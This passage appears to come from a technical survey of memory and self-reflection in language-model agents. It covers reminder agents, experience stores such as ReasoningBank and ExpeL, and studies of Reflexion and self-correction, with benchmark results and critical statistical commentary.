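The memory agent then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or writes nothing. Its instructions encourage it to write one only when something in the bank is likely to affect the next decision, such as a rule the agent is about to break or a command that has already failed. The program adds the reminder to that call only, so reminders do not pile up in the context as the scratchpad notes did.

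Successful reminders often came just before an action that would change something. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed the customer as a regular member. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no memory agent, but when it had one, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified records.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent, a gain of seven tasks. Opus 4.6's score as the working agent rose from 43.5 to 45.9 percent, a gain of two tasks. On τ²-Bench, a set of 278 simulated customer-service conversations, Sonnet's score rose from 55.0 to 61.8 percent and Opus's from 66.2 to 68.7 percent.

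Sonnet was therefore getting help from a stronger model, and the gain might come from the advice more than from the memory. The paper compares several versions on τ²-Bench with Sonnet as the working agent. (The full version scores 61.2 percent in this comparison and 61.8 in the main results.)

| Version | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
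| Full memory agent | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Mem0, a general retrieval system | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

*Remember When It Matters* concludes that the full version works best because it has the highest average across the three domains. That average weights the domains equally, so the 50 airline conversations count as much as the 114 in each of the other two. Of all 278 conversations, the full version passed 170, constant reminders passed 171, and Mem0 and reminders without a bank passed 169 each. These differences are far too small to show that either the bank or the option of silence matters. Most of the gain appeared even when the second model kept no memory.

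An experiment with open-weight models provides better evidence that the memory agent need not be stronger than the agent it helps. Qwen3.5-27B served as the memory agent for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Before training, it slightly lowered the average reward on a set of terminal tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on the records of a prompted memory agent and then with reinforcement learning, it raised the reward to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained version raised the success rate from 37.6 to 41.1 percent, a gain of three tasks. These changes are small too, but they suggest that the same design can hurt or help depending on how good the memory agent is. Even the prompted Opus version sometimes presented a guess as a fact or raised needless concerns, and it requires extra calls to a frontier model at every step.

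### What a fixed budget can isolate

When an agent's context simply grows, it is hard to tell which part of it helped. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose memory they could separate into parts. The agent plays the card game Slay the Spire 2. A typical run involves 67 strategic calls to the language model, while fixed routines or a faster model handle about 500 smaller decisions.

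For each strategic decision, the program builds a new message from five layers: general instructions, the format of the situation and its legal actions, game rules, summaries of past games, and strategy guides for particular situations. It never includes the raw conversation from earlier decisions. The median message is about 5,000 tokens long, and messages do not grow as the game goes on.

Because each layer has its own place, Cheng and colleagues could remove one without changing the others. They compared five versions over ten games each at the lowest difficulty. The agent won three games with a stripped-down prompt and four with the full prompt but no memory. It won six with strategy guides, whether people wrote them or the program filled in templates. It also won six when summaries of past games were added.

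Ten games per version are too few to confirm even the largest of these differences, three wins against six. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher exact test, $p \approx 0.37$). If the true win rates were 30 and 60 percent, detecting the difference four times out of five would take roughly 40 to 50 games per version.

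The benefit also depended on the model. Guides and summaries derived from Gemini 3.1 Pro's games raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game.

These results don't establish that a fixed budget beats a growing context. Two public agents that resend the whole conversation at each decision lost all five of their games, and in the worst run the prompt reached about 500,000 tokens. But they also differed from *AgenticSTS* in game version, reasoning settings and the number of actions per model call. A fair test needs a growing-context version of the same agent, which Cheng and colleagues leave to future work.

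### Training models to manage their context

*RECAP* trains models to write better summaries, and the Qwen memory agent learned when to give reminders. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of memory decisions by training two small models to choose among seven operations. Three add, revise or delete entries in a store. The other four fetch an entry into the context, filter the context, summarise it, or restore part of the task's full history to recover a detail that a summary left out. The program empties the store after every task, so in these experiments it serves as working memory, although the paper calls it long-term memory.

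Training such a model is difficult because the effect of an operation may appear much later. If an agent filters out a useful fact at step 5 and fails at step 30, the failure alone does not identify the cause. Sun and colleagues therefore use two verifiers. The local verifier scores each operation for relevance, agreement with the evidence, progress and how well it preserves information. After the task, the global verifier judges whether the evidence is coherent and whether the final memory agrees with what the agent observed. The program combines the global verifier's scores with measures of the answer's correctness, the supporting facts found and efficiency. The training signal for operation $t$ in attempt $k$ is

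$$A_{t,k} = A^{\text{local}}_{t,k} + A^{\text{global}}_{k} - c_{t,k}.$$

The local term compares an operation with others of the same type, and the global term compares the attempt with other attempts at the same task. The penalty $c_{t,k}$ applies when an operation breaks a fixed rule, for example by overflowing the context. A harmful deletion can therefore receive a lower score than the other operations in a successful attempt.

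Sun and colleagues trained the models only on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and tested them on that benchmark and four interactive ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0 points, compared with 28.1 without a memory system and 42.0 with AgeMem, the best rival method. A version with the same operations and training but no feedback from the verifiers averaged 41.8, so the verifiers added about 6 points. They added about as much for Qwen3-4B. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 40.2 percent to 44.7 with local feedback, 43.3 with global feedback and 46.3 with both.

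The verifiers run only during training, so they make careful memory operations more likely but do not check the note an agent bases a conclusion on. Sun and colleagues also did not establish how the system handles conflicting memories, such as one record that a test passed at step 8 and another that it later failed.

In *LOONGREFLECT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to remove unreliable work from their context. The agents have two extra actions, reflecting and backtracking. When an agent reflects, it writes down the verified evidence, the risks of its current approach, a step it could return to, and whether to continue or go back. When it backtracks, the program removes everything after the chosen step from the context and leaves a short lesson, such as the assumption that proved false. In Gumaan's experiments with failed tool calls, leaving a short description also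 worked better than plain deletion.

A teacher version of the model helps train these actions. It receives hints based on the whole search, including abandoned branches, but with the final answer hidden. The agent learns to match the teacher's reflections. Because a reflection can look sensible without helping, Zhang and colleagues also reward the agent for correct final answers.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method averaged an F1 score of 46.2 with Qwen2.5-3B and 49.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, each about 12.6 points above the best rival. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Removing the reflect action lowered the smaller model's score to 30.8, and removing backtracking lowered it to 33.1. The model scored 30.3 before this training, so removing reflection erased nearly all of the gain. Part of the drop may arise because the rest of the method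 is built around these two actions.

The gains on two mathematics benchmarks were much smaller, at 1.2 and 1.8 points over the same rival. These problems involve no search, so the context has no irrelevant documents to clear. Both training studies used models with at most 7 billion weights, and frontier models may gain less.

### When notes repay their cost

Notes helped most when the agent had no other access to the information in them. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps and found that without short-term memory they were essentially unusable and their score for retaining information fell to zero. *HyMem* (2026) describes an agent that periodically condenses its history and relies on structured notes about milestones and current goals. Without these notes, its success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions,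 and by 18.6 on GAIA. Because these agents depend on their notes by design, the figures do not show how they would compare with an agent that could keep its full history.

Notes add less when the agent can search a complete log. PRO-LONG, an agent with such a log, scored 41.2 when it used GPT-5.5 to play 25 games, and its score fell by only 2.9 points when it had no tools for writing or editing files. Clearing its files after every call made little difference to its score, but lowered the score of a version without the log by about four points. A log also preserves evidence that notes omit, such as how many tests ran at step 8.

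The overhead of memory outweighed its benefit for several models in Khanal and colleagues' study, which kept the history visible and set tight limits on steps and tokens. The untrained Qwen memory agent also did more harm than good. In *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026), extra retrieval raised the scores of simpler memory systems but made them considerably slower.

Instructions that restrict what an agent may do should stay in the context even when notes barely raise the success rate. They are short, summaries often omit them, and an agent cannot reconstruct them from its files. The program can copy them from the user's message into every prompt, which adds a few tokens and uses none of the agent's steps.

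## How do experience stores work, and how much do they help?

An experience store keeps records from one task for use in later ones, unlike the notes and reminders described so far, which serve a single task. ReasoningBank, a 2025 store of short written lessons, raised three models' success rates on web tasks by 5 to 8 percentage points over the same agents without memory. Other stores have produced much larger gains, and some have made agents perform worse than they did with no memory.

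### Early designs

*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 characters, each controlled by a language model, in a simulated town. Each character had a memory stream, a list of plain-language records such as "The refrigerator is empty". When the character had to act, the program scored every record,

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance},$$

and showed the model as many of the top-scoring records as its context could hold. Recency falls exponentially with the time since the program last retrieved the record. For importance, the model rates each event from 1 to 10 when it happens; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The program compares each record's embedding with that of the current situation, and scales all three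 parts to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

Two or three times a day, the model also wrote reflections, which were general conclusions, for example that one character was dedicated to his research. It listed the records that supported each reflection, and the program stored these links, so a reader could trace the conclusion back to its evidence.

One hundred people ranked the characters' interview answers by how believable they were. The full design scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 without access to the memory stream. Believable answers could still be wrong. For example, one character correctly remembered that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that the neighbour would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme.

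*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs instead of sentences. Its agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, by running code that GPT-4 wrote. The agent added a program to its library only after the program had run in the game and a separate GPT-4 call had judged the task complete. The library indexed each program by an embedding of its description. For a new task, the agent drafted a rough plan and retrieved the five programs whose descriptions were closest to that plan. New programs could call old ones, so complicated skills could build on simple ones.

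The library mostly saved the agent time. In a new world, the agent completed all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, in about 19 rounds of prompting each. Without the library, it completed 11, in about 30 rounds each. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which completed none of the 12 attempts on its own and four with the library.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined raw and condensed experience. The agent practised on training tasks, retrying failures with Reflexion, and the program saved the successful trajectories. GPT-4 then built a list of insights by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task and by looking for patterns across successes at different tasks. It could add an insight, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. Each new insight started with a count of two, and the program deleted it if the count reached zero. In the test, the agent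 read the whole list along with successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks, and had one try at each task.

With an experience store, the agent's success rate rose from 40 to 59 percent on the household tasks in ALFWorld and from 28 to 39 percent on HotpotQA's questions. When the agent used only one form of experience, trajectories helped more on household tasks (55 percent, against 50 for insights) and insights helped more on questions (36 percent, against 31 for trajectories). The gain on ALFWorld depended largely on retrieving relevant trajectories. When the researchers replaced the most similar trajectories with random ones, the score fell to 42.5 percent, barely above the 40 percent the agent achieved without a store.

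Some of ExpeL's gain came from using a stronger model, GPT-4, to write the insights, while GPT-3.5 did the tasks. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the insights, the HotpotQA score was 32 percent instead of 39. When GPT-4 wrote them with the agent's own reflections as extra material, the score was 29 percent. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented details.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines for using websites, called workflows. Each has a description and a series of steps, with placeholders for details that vary. For example, a request to buy dry cat food yields a workflow for finding any product by name. The agent keeps a separate collection for each website and reads all of it, so it needs no search. When it has no labelled examples, it works through the tasks in order, a model judges each attempt, and those it judges successful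 become workflows.

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. GPT-4 with workflows completed 35.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 23.5 percent for BrowserGym, the best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites.

### Updating the store after every task

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, kept the whole store in one document of tips, solution sketches and code. After the model answers question $x_i$ with $\tilde{y}_i$, it takes the role of a curator and rewrites the document:

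$$M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i).$$

The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution is worth keeping. In another version, the program first finds the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and then the curator updates the document before the model answers the new question.

The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's score rose from 10 percent to 99 percent on a set of 100 puzzles. Early in the series, it wrote a short program that tried every combination. The program was saved in the document, and GPT-4o reused it for the remaining puzzles. With the same instructions but an empty document, GPT-4o scored 19 percent.

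Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same puzzles rose only from 12 to 14 percent, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. A store of this kind can help a model reuse a good method, but the model has to find the method first. Claude improved more on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where its score rose from 23 to 50 percent, or from 7 to 15 correct answers out of 30. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little, because they solved too few problems to fill the document with good solutions.

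A model that rewrites a long document in full can also delete most of it. To prevent this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, replaced the full rewrite with small edits. Their system, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model fills three roles:

- **Generator:** attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
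- **Reflector:** studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
- **Curator:** turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings. DeepSeek-V3.1 played all three roles, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model's advice, whereas some of ExpeL's did.

The agent without a playbook averaged 42.4 percent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other everyday apps. ACE raised this by up to 17.1 points, using only the results of running the agent's code. It beat strong rival methods by an average of 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial analysis.

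ACE's published code appears to do less tidying than its design describes. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which used ACE as a baseline, reports that the code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively. The study limited the playbook to 100 entries during training to keep it from growing too long.

### ReasoningBank, step by step

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a store that starts empty and grows as the agent works through a series of tasks. Nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded. Each task goes through four stages.

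**Retrieval.** The program computes an embedding $q$ of the new task's description and compares it with the embedding $q_i$ of every past task by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, q_i) = \frac{q \cdot q_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert q_i \rVert}.$$

The program compares task descriptions as lists of numbers, and the similarity value is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. By default, it adds the lessons from the single most similar past task to the agent's instructions. The agent must then state at each step whether it will use each lesson. The search ignores the lessons themselves, so it will miss a useful lesson from a task with a very different description.

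After the attempt, the same model reads the task, the agent's actions, the final web page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.

**Extraction.** The model then writes up to three lessons, or memory items. It is instructed to explain why the approach worked if the attempt succeeded, or what went wrong and how to prevent it if the attempt failed. Items must not name particular websites or queries, which should make them useful for other tasks. The two example items below are modelled on cases in the paper.

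| Field | From a success | From a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Open the complete history | Narrow the search first |
| Description | Look past summary tables when a question covers all records. | Use precise terms and filters before browsing results. |
| Content | A table of recent orders leaves out older ones. To find the earliest order, open the full list and go to its last page. | A vague search term returned many unrelated products. Add specific words, then filter by category before comparing items. |

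**Addition.** The program appends the new items to the store with the task and the original trajectory. It doesn't merge, revise or delete anything. The store therefore keeps the evidence behind each item, but a later agent sees only the item's title and content.

The judge is often wrong. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the benchmark's verdicts 72.7 percent of the time. In one of the paper's cases, an agent without memory was asked for the date of a customer's first purchase but gave the date of the most recent one, because it looked only at the table of recent orders. If a judge accepted such an answer, the model would explain why reading that table is a good strategy, and the program would save the explanation as a lesson.

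Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping a chosen share of the correct ones. Success rates were similar when 70 to 90 percent of labels were correct and highest when all of them were. The researchers conclude that the system tolerates an unreliable judge. The similar rates may instead be because many lessons are general advice, such as using filters, which is sound whether or not the attempt succeeded.

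### Results with and without memory

The main test used 684 WebArena tasks and left out the map site because of technical problems. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory and with two other stores: Synapse, which shows the agent raw trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory. The last column adds memory-aware test-time scaling, in which the agent makes several attempts at each task.

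| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

With ReasoningBank, the two Gemini models completed about 57 and 49 more tasks than with no memory, and Claude completed about 31 more. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would typically shift each difference by about 2.7 points (one standard error). The Gemini gains are well beyond that, while Claude's gain of 4.6 points is weaker evidence. But the tasks aren't fully independent, because an early lesson can affect many later attempts. Repeating the test with the tasks in different orders would show how much the results depend on which lessons the agent happens to learn early.

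In a comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse than no memory when used with Claude. Its largest gain was 3.6 points, far below the 12 points reported in 2024. The models were newer and already performed better without memory. The researchers also gave every store the same retrieval method to isolate the effect of its contents, so the agent presumably no longer saw a website's whole collection of workflows.

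Agents with ReasoningBank also took fewer steps. The average fell from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 8.8 to 7.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8.0 to 7.3 with Claude. In one shopping task, the agent without memory took 29 steps, many of them to look for the men's shoes filter. A stored lesson about category filters helped the agent with ReasoningBank finish in 10. The shorter attempts offset about 40 percent of the tokens used for judging attempts and writing lessons. Overall, ReasoningBank used 4.3 percent more tokens per task than the agent without memory.

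On the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 34.2 to 38.8 percent, and its average number of steps fell from 30.3 to 27.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0 to 57.4 percent, and its average fell from 21.1 to 19.8 steps. These gains of 23 and 17 problems are consistent with the web results, but the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so neither gain is convincing alone.

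Learning from failures helped ReasoningBank modestly. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0 percent without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only, and 49.7 percent, or six more tasks, with lessons from failures as well. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2 percent. This makes sense because Agent Workflow Memory stores routines for the agent to copy, and a failed routine is a bad example, while ReasoningBank turns failures into warnings.

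The agent's success rate fell as it was shown lessons from more past tasks, from 49.7 percent with one task to 46.0 with two, 45.5 with three and 44.4 with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional lessons may conflict or distract the agent. The program also adds past tasks in order of similarity, so each one is less relevant than the last.

Unlike Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank helped a small model. Gemma 3 12B, with 12 billion weights, improved from 17.1 to 24.1 percent on the shopping tasks. The tasks may explain the difference. Even a weak model can notice that a shop has filters, but if it can't solve a competition problem, it has no correct solution to save.

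### Comparing several attempts at one task

An agent that tries a task once may not know which of its choices led to success or failure. Test-time scaling means spending more computation while the agent works on a task, for instance by making several attempts. Ouyang and colleagues use the extra attempts to write better lessons.

In the parallel version, the agent makes $k$ separate attempts at the same task, all with the same retrieved lessons. The model then compares the attempts, looking for choices that the successful ones share and mistakes that explain the failures, and writes up to five lessons for the whole group. If three attempts applied a category filter and succeeded while two browsed without one and failed, the filter probably mattered. In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and rechecks it several times, and the model also draws lessons from the notes it makes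 while rechecking.

The table's results with scaling use five parallel attempts per task but score one chosen at random. The further gains of 2.4 to 3.0 points therefore come from better lessons, not from picking the best of five answers. They are small for a method that makes five times as many attempts, although they appeared with all three models.

An agent that can choose among its attempts gains more. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash made five attempts and selected the one it considered best. This method raised its success rate from 49.7 to 55.1 percent, compared with 52.4 percent when it wrote lessons from each attempt separately. Without memory, five attempts raised the rate only from 39.0 to 42.2 percent.

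At least one of the five attempts succeeded in 62.1 percent of tasks, so in about 7 percent of all tasks the model selected a wrong attempt when it had a correct one. Better lessons improved the attempts, but the model still had trouble selecting the correct ones.

### Effect sizes in 2026

*RRM* (Fan, Zhuo and Zou, 2026) describes a store of search strategies for an agent that answers questions about long videos by searching a record of what happens in them. One strategy for finding out where someone went next is to locate the event the agent knows about and then search the segments that follow. The program consults the store only when a search has stalled, for example because the agent repeats a query or finds nothing new. It then turns the strategy into a new query, and the model that writes the answer is never given the stored text.

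The complete system beat M3-Agent, the agent it extends, by 9.1, 5.8 and 7.4 points on three benchmarks. The experience store accounted for only 3.1, 2.8 and 3.9 points of these gains, and merging and pruning its entries added another 1.3 to 1.6. The rest came from a component that repairs bad queries using only information from the current task.

Where the program put the experience also mattered. When Fan and colleagues placed it directly in the answering model's context, the system scored 34.9, 53.3 and 59.0 percent on the three benchmarks. With query repair and no store, it had scored 34.9, 50.2 and 58.6 percent. Showing the experience to the answering model therefore added almost nothing on two of the three benchmarks.

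Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, report larger gains with a text-based store called MSCE. It writes a general procedure only after similar steps have proved useful in several separate tasks. A procedure becomes a skill that the agent can call if the steps linked to it score better than other steps and recent evidence still fits it. Before the program adds a skill, fixed checks confirm that it cites real records and uses only tools that appear in them. The program then tracks how reliable each skill is:

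$$\eta = \frac{n_{\text{pass}} + 1}{n_{\text{trial}} + 2}.$$

A new skill starts with a score of 0.5. If its first three uses succeed, the score rises to 0.8, and a failure on the fourth use lowers it to 0.67. Skills with low scores drop out of normal use.

The table compares MSCE's results on EvoAgentBench, a benchmark that covers five kinds of work, with those of six rival systems and of the same agent without memory.

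| Domain | No memory | Six rivals | MSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 12.3% | 12.3–21.5% | 26.2% |
| Mathematics | 30.0% | 28.0–43.0% | 47.0% |
| Software engineering | 38.5% | 26.9–38.5% | 53.8% |
| Code implementation | 51.3% | 48.7–61.5% | 61.5% |
| Knowledge work | 44.8% | 31.0–48.3% | 53.4% |

MSCE's gains range from 8.6 to 17 points, but the test sets seem to be small. The software engineering percentages are consistent with a set of 26 tasks, in which case the gain there would be four tasks. The rivals' results suggest that adding memory can also hurt performance. In software engineering, none of the six rivals did better than the agent without memory, and four did worse. Across all five domains, 9 of the 30 rival scores were below the no-memory baseline. However, MSCE's developers ran this comparison, and the rivals might do better if their own developers ran them.

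### Similar tasks, short series and uncertain labels

Experience stores are most likely to help when tasks resemble one another, as they do in most of these tests. The same program can solve every Game of 24 puzzle. Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, so a routine that solves one task may solve several others almost unchanged.

To test whether workflows helped only with near-copies of earlier tasks, Wang, Mao and colleagues kept only one task from each template. Their agent completed 33.2 percent of these tasks, against 20.5 percent for a version of BrowserGym without workflows. Workflows therefore helped with more than near-copies, though the tasks were all on the same five websites.

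Evidence for transfer between different settings is weaker. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 adapt insights from HotpotQA to FEVER, a fact-checking test, and success rose from 63 to 70 percent, but both tests involve searching Wikipedia with the same tool. Ouyang and colleagues cite WebArena tasks that span several websites as a sign that ReasoningBank's lessons transfer well. ReasoningBank completed only one or two more of these 29 tasks than the agent without memory, depending on the model.

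On Mind2Web, a benchmark that includes 912 tasks from unfamiliar kinds of websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash with ReasoningBank got 36.6 percent of individual steps right, up from 31.9 percent. But it completed only 1.6 percent of whole tasks, up from 1.0 percent.

The test series were also short. ReasoningBank was tested on 684 WebArena tasks and 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, numbers that an agent in daily use could pass within months. Much of the benefit can come early, as it did on WebArena's map site, where Agent Workflow Memory improved quickly over the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. A short test can capture that rise but miss what happens later, and some stores get worse as a model keeps updating them. The individual tasks were short too, at about 10 steps on WebArena and 20 to 30 on SWE-bench Verified, so the results provide little evidence about lessons drawn from attempts of several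 hundred steps.

The results are hard to compare because the systems find out in different ways whether an attempt succeeded. ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and the online version of Agent Workflow Memory let a model decide. RRM receives the correct answers after each batch of 64 questions, and MSCE receives a score from the environment or comments from a user. An agent at work may get none of this outside feedback. A model's judgments were right 72.7 percent of the time on the short shopping tasks, but they may be less accurate on long attempts, which have more steps where it could miss an error.

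Even a correctly labelled lesson can become false. WebArena's sites keep the same layout throughout a test, so advice about where to find the order history stays correct, but a real shop may redesign its pages. MSCE would rate a skill as less reliable if it began to fail, while ReasoningBank would keep the old lesson and continue to retrieve it for similar tasks.

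## When does self-reflection correct mistakes?

Reflection works best when a test or the environment has already shown that something is wrong. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tried GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems. It solved 60 percent with a single attempt at each, 68 percent when it ran tests and reflected on the failures, and 52 percent when it reflected without running tests. Models have improved a great deal since, but studies from 2026 still find that a model gains little or nothing by reviewing its own answer without outside help.

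### Reflexion: attempt, judge, write, retry

Reflexion uses a language model in up to three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflecting model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The evaluator can be a model, a fixed rule or a comparison with the correct answer. For attempt $t$ with trajectory $\tau_t$, the steps are

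$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem), \qquad mem \leftarrow mem \cup \{sr_t\}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the evaluator's score, $sr_t$ is the written reflection and $mem$ is the list of earlier reflections. The actor then restarts the task with $mem$ in its context. The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The program usually keeps only the last one to three reflections so they fit in the context window.

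In one household task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp is, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent notes that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the next attempt, it goes there first and finishes in a few actions.

An agent using Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than the same agent retrying without reflections. Most of the benefit came from a simple rule that made the agent reflect and start again if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, gains ranged from 12 to 25 points, depending on the model and the set-up. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, accuracy rose from 80 to 91 percent.

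In the HotpotQA test, the program compared each of the agent's answers with the correct one and told the agent whether to try again. An agent in ordinary use would not have this help. Even so, in a version of the test that supplied the relevant documents, written reflections improved results by 8 points more than showing the agent its previous attempt did.

Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a simulated shopping test. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They suggest that the task needs more varied searches than the agent would try. Reflexion also did not help a weaker model, StarChat-beta, which solved 26 percent of HumanEval problems with or without it.

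### When the agent writes its own tests

The programming agent had no correct answers to consult. It wrote up to six unit tests, small checks that compare a piece of code's output with an expected result, and submitted its program once the tests passed. This worked well on HumanEval, but on MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent.

Shinn and colleagues attribute uncorrected mistakes to false passes, in which a wrong program passes the agent's tests and the agent stops without reflecting on the mistake. Of the MBPP programs that passed, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

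Reflexion scored three points lower than GPT-4 alone on MBPP. Unless the drop was chance, Reflexion must have turned some correct programs into wrong ones. False passes explain why it had little to gain, but they don't fully explain the drop, because when a wrong program passes on the first attempt, the agent submits the same program GPT-4 would have submitted. Faulty tests could explain the rest. Of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests, 59 percent were correct, and an agent that rewrites a correct program to satisfy a faulty test may end up with a wrong program that passes.

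The results in Rust, another programming language, also suggest that false passes only partly explain when self-reflection helps. On the Rust version of MBPP, the false-pass rate was again about 16 percent, yet accuracy rose from 71 to 75 percent. GPT-4 initially made more mistakes in Rust, so there were more errors for the tests to catch.

The experiment on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60 percent of the problems with neither, 60 percent with tests alone, 52 percent with reflections alone, and 68 percent with both. It therefore needed both to improve, although each eight-point difference is only four problems.

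### Reviewing an answer without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier gains from self-correction depended on oracle labels, which are correct answers available to the program. In Reflexion's question-answering test, for example, the program used these labels to determine when the model should stop revising. The paper compared this arrangement with intrinsic self-correction, in which the model alone decided whether to change its answer.

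| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In all six cases, accuracy fell when the models reviewed their own answers and rose with oracle labels.

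A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

so revision helps only if $(1-a)f > ab$. On GSM8K, GPT-4 started at 95.5 percent. To gain anything, it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Oracle labels set $b$ to zero because the program never asks the model to revise a right answer. Accuracy then can't fall, and even random guesses would raise it.

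GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Its score fell much further on CommonSenseQA. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

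How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the request. With the best of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by only half a point on each of two benchmarks, or one question in 200. So the evidence that self-review fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does serious harm.

Some reported gains also came from a poor first prompt. In a constrained writing test, the feedback prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When the researchers added these instructions to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

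### Finding an error and fixing it

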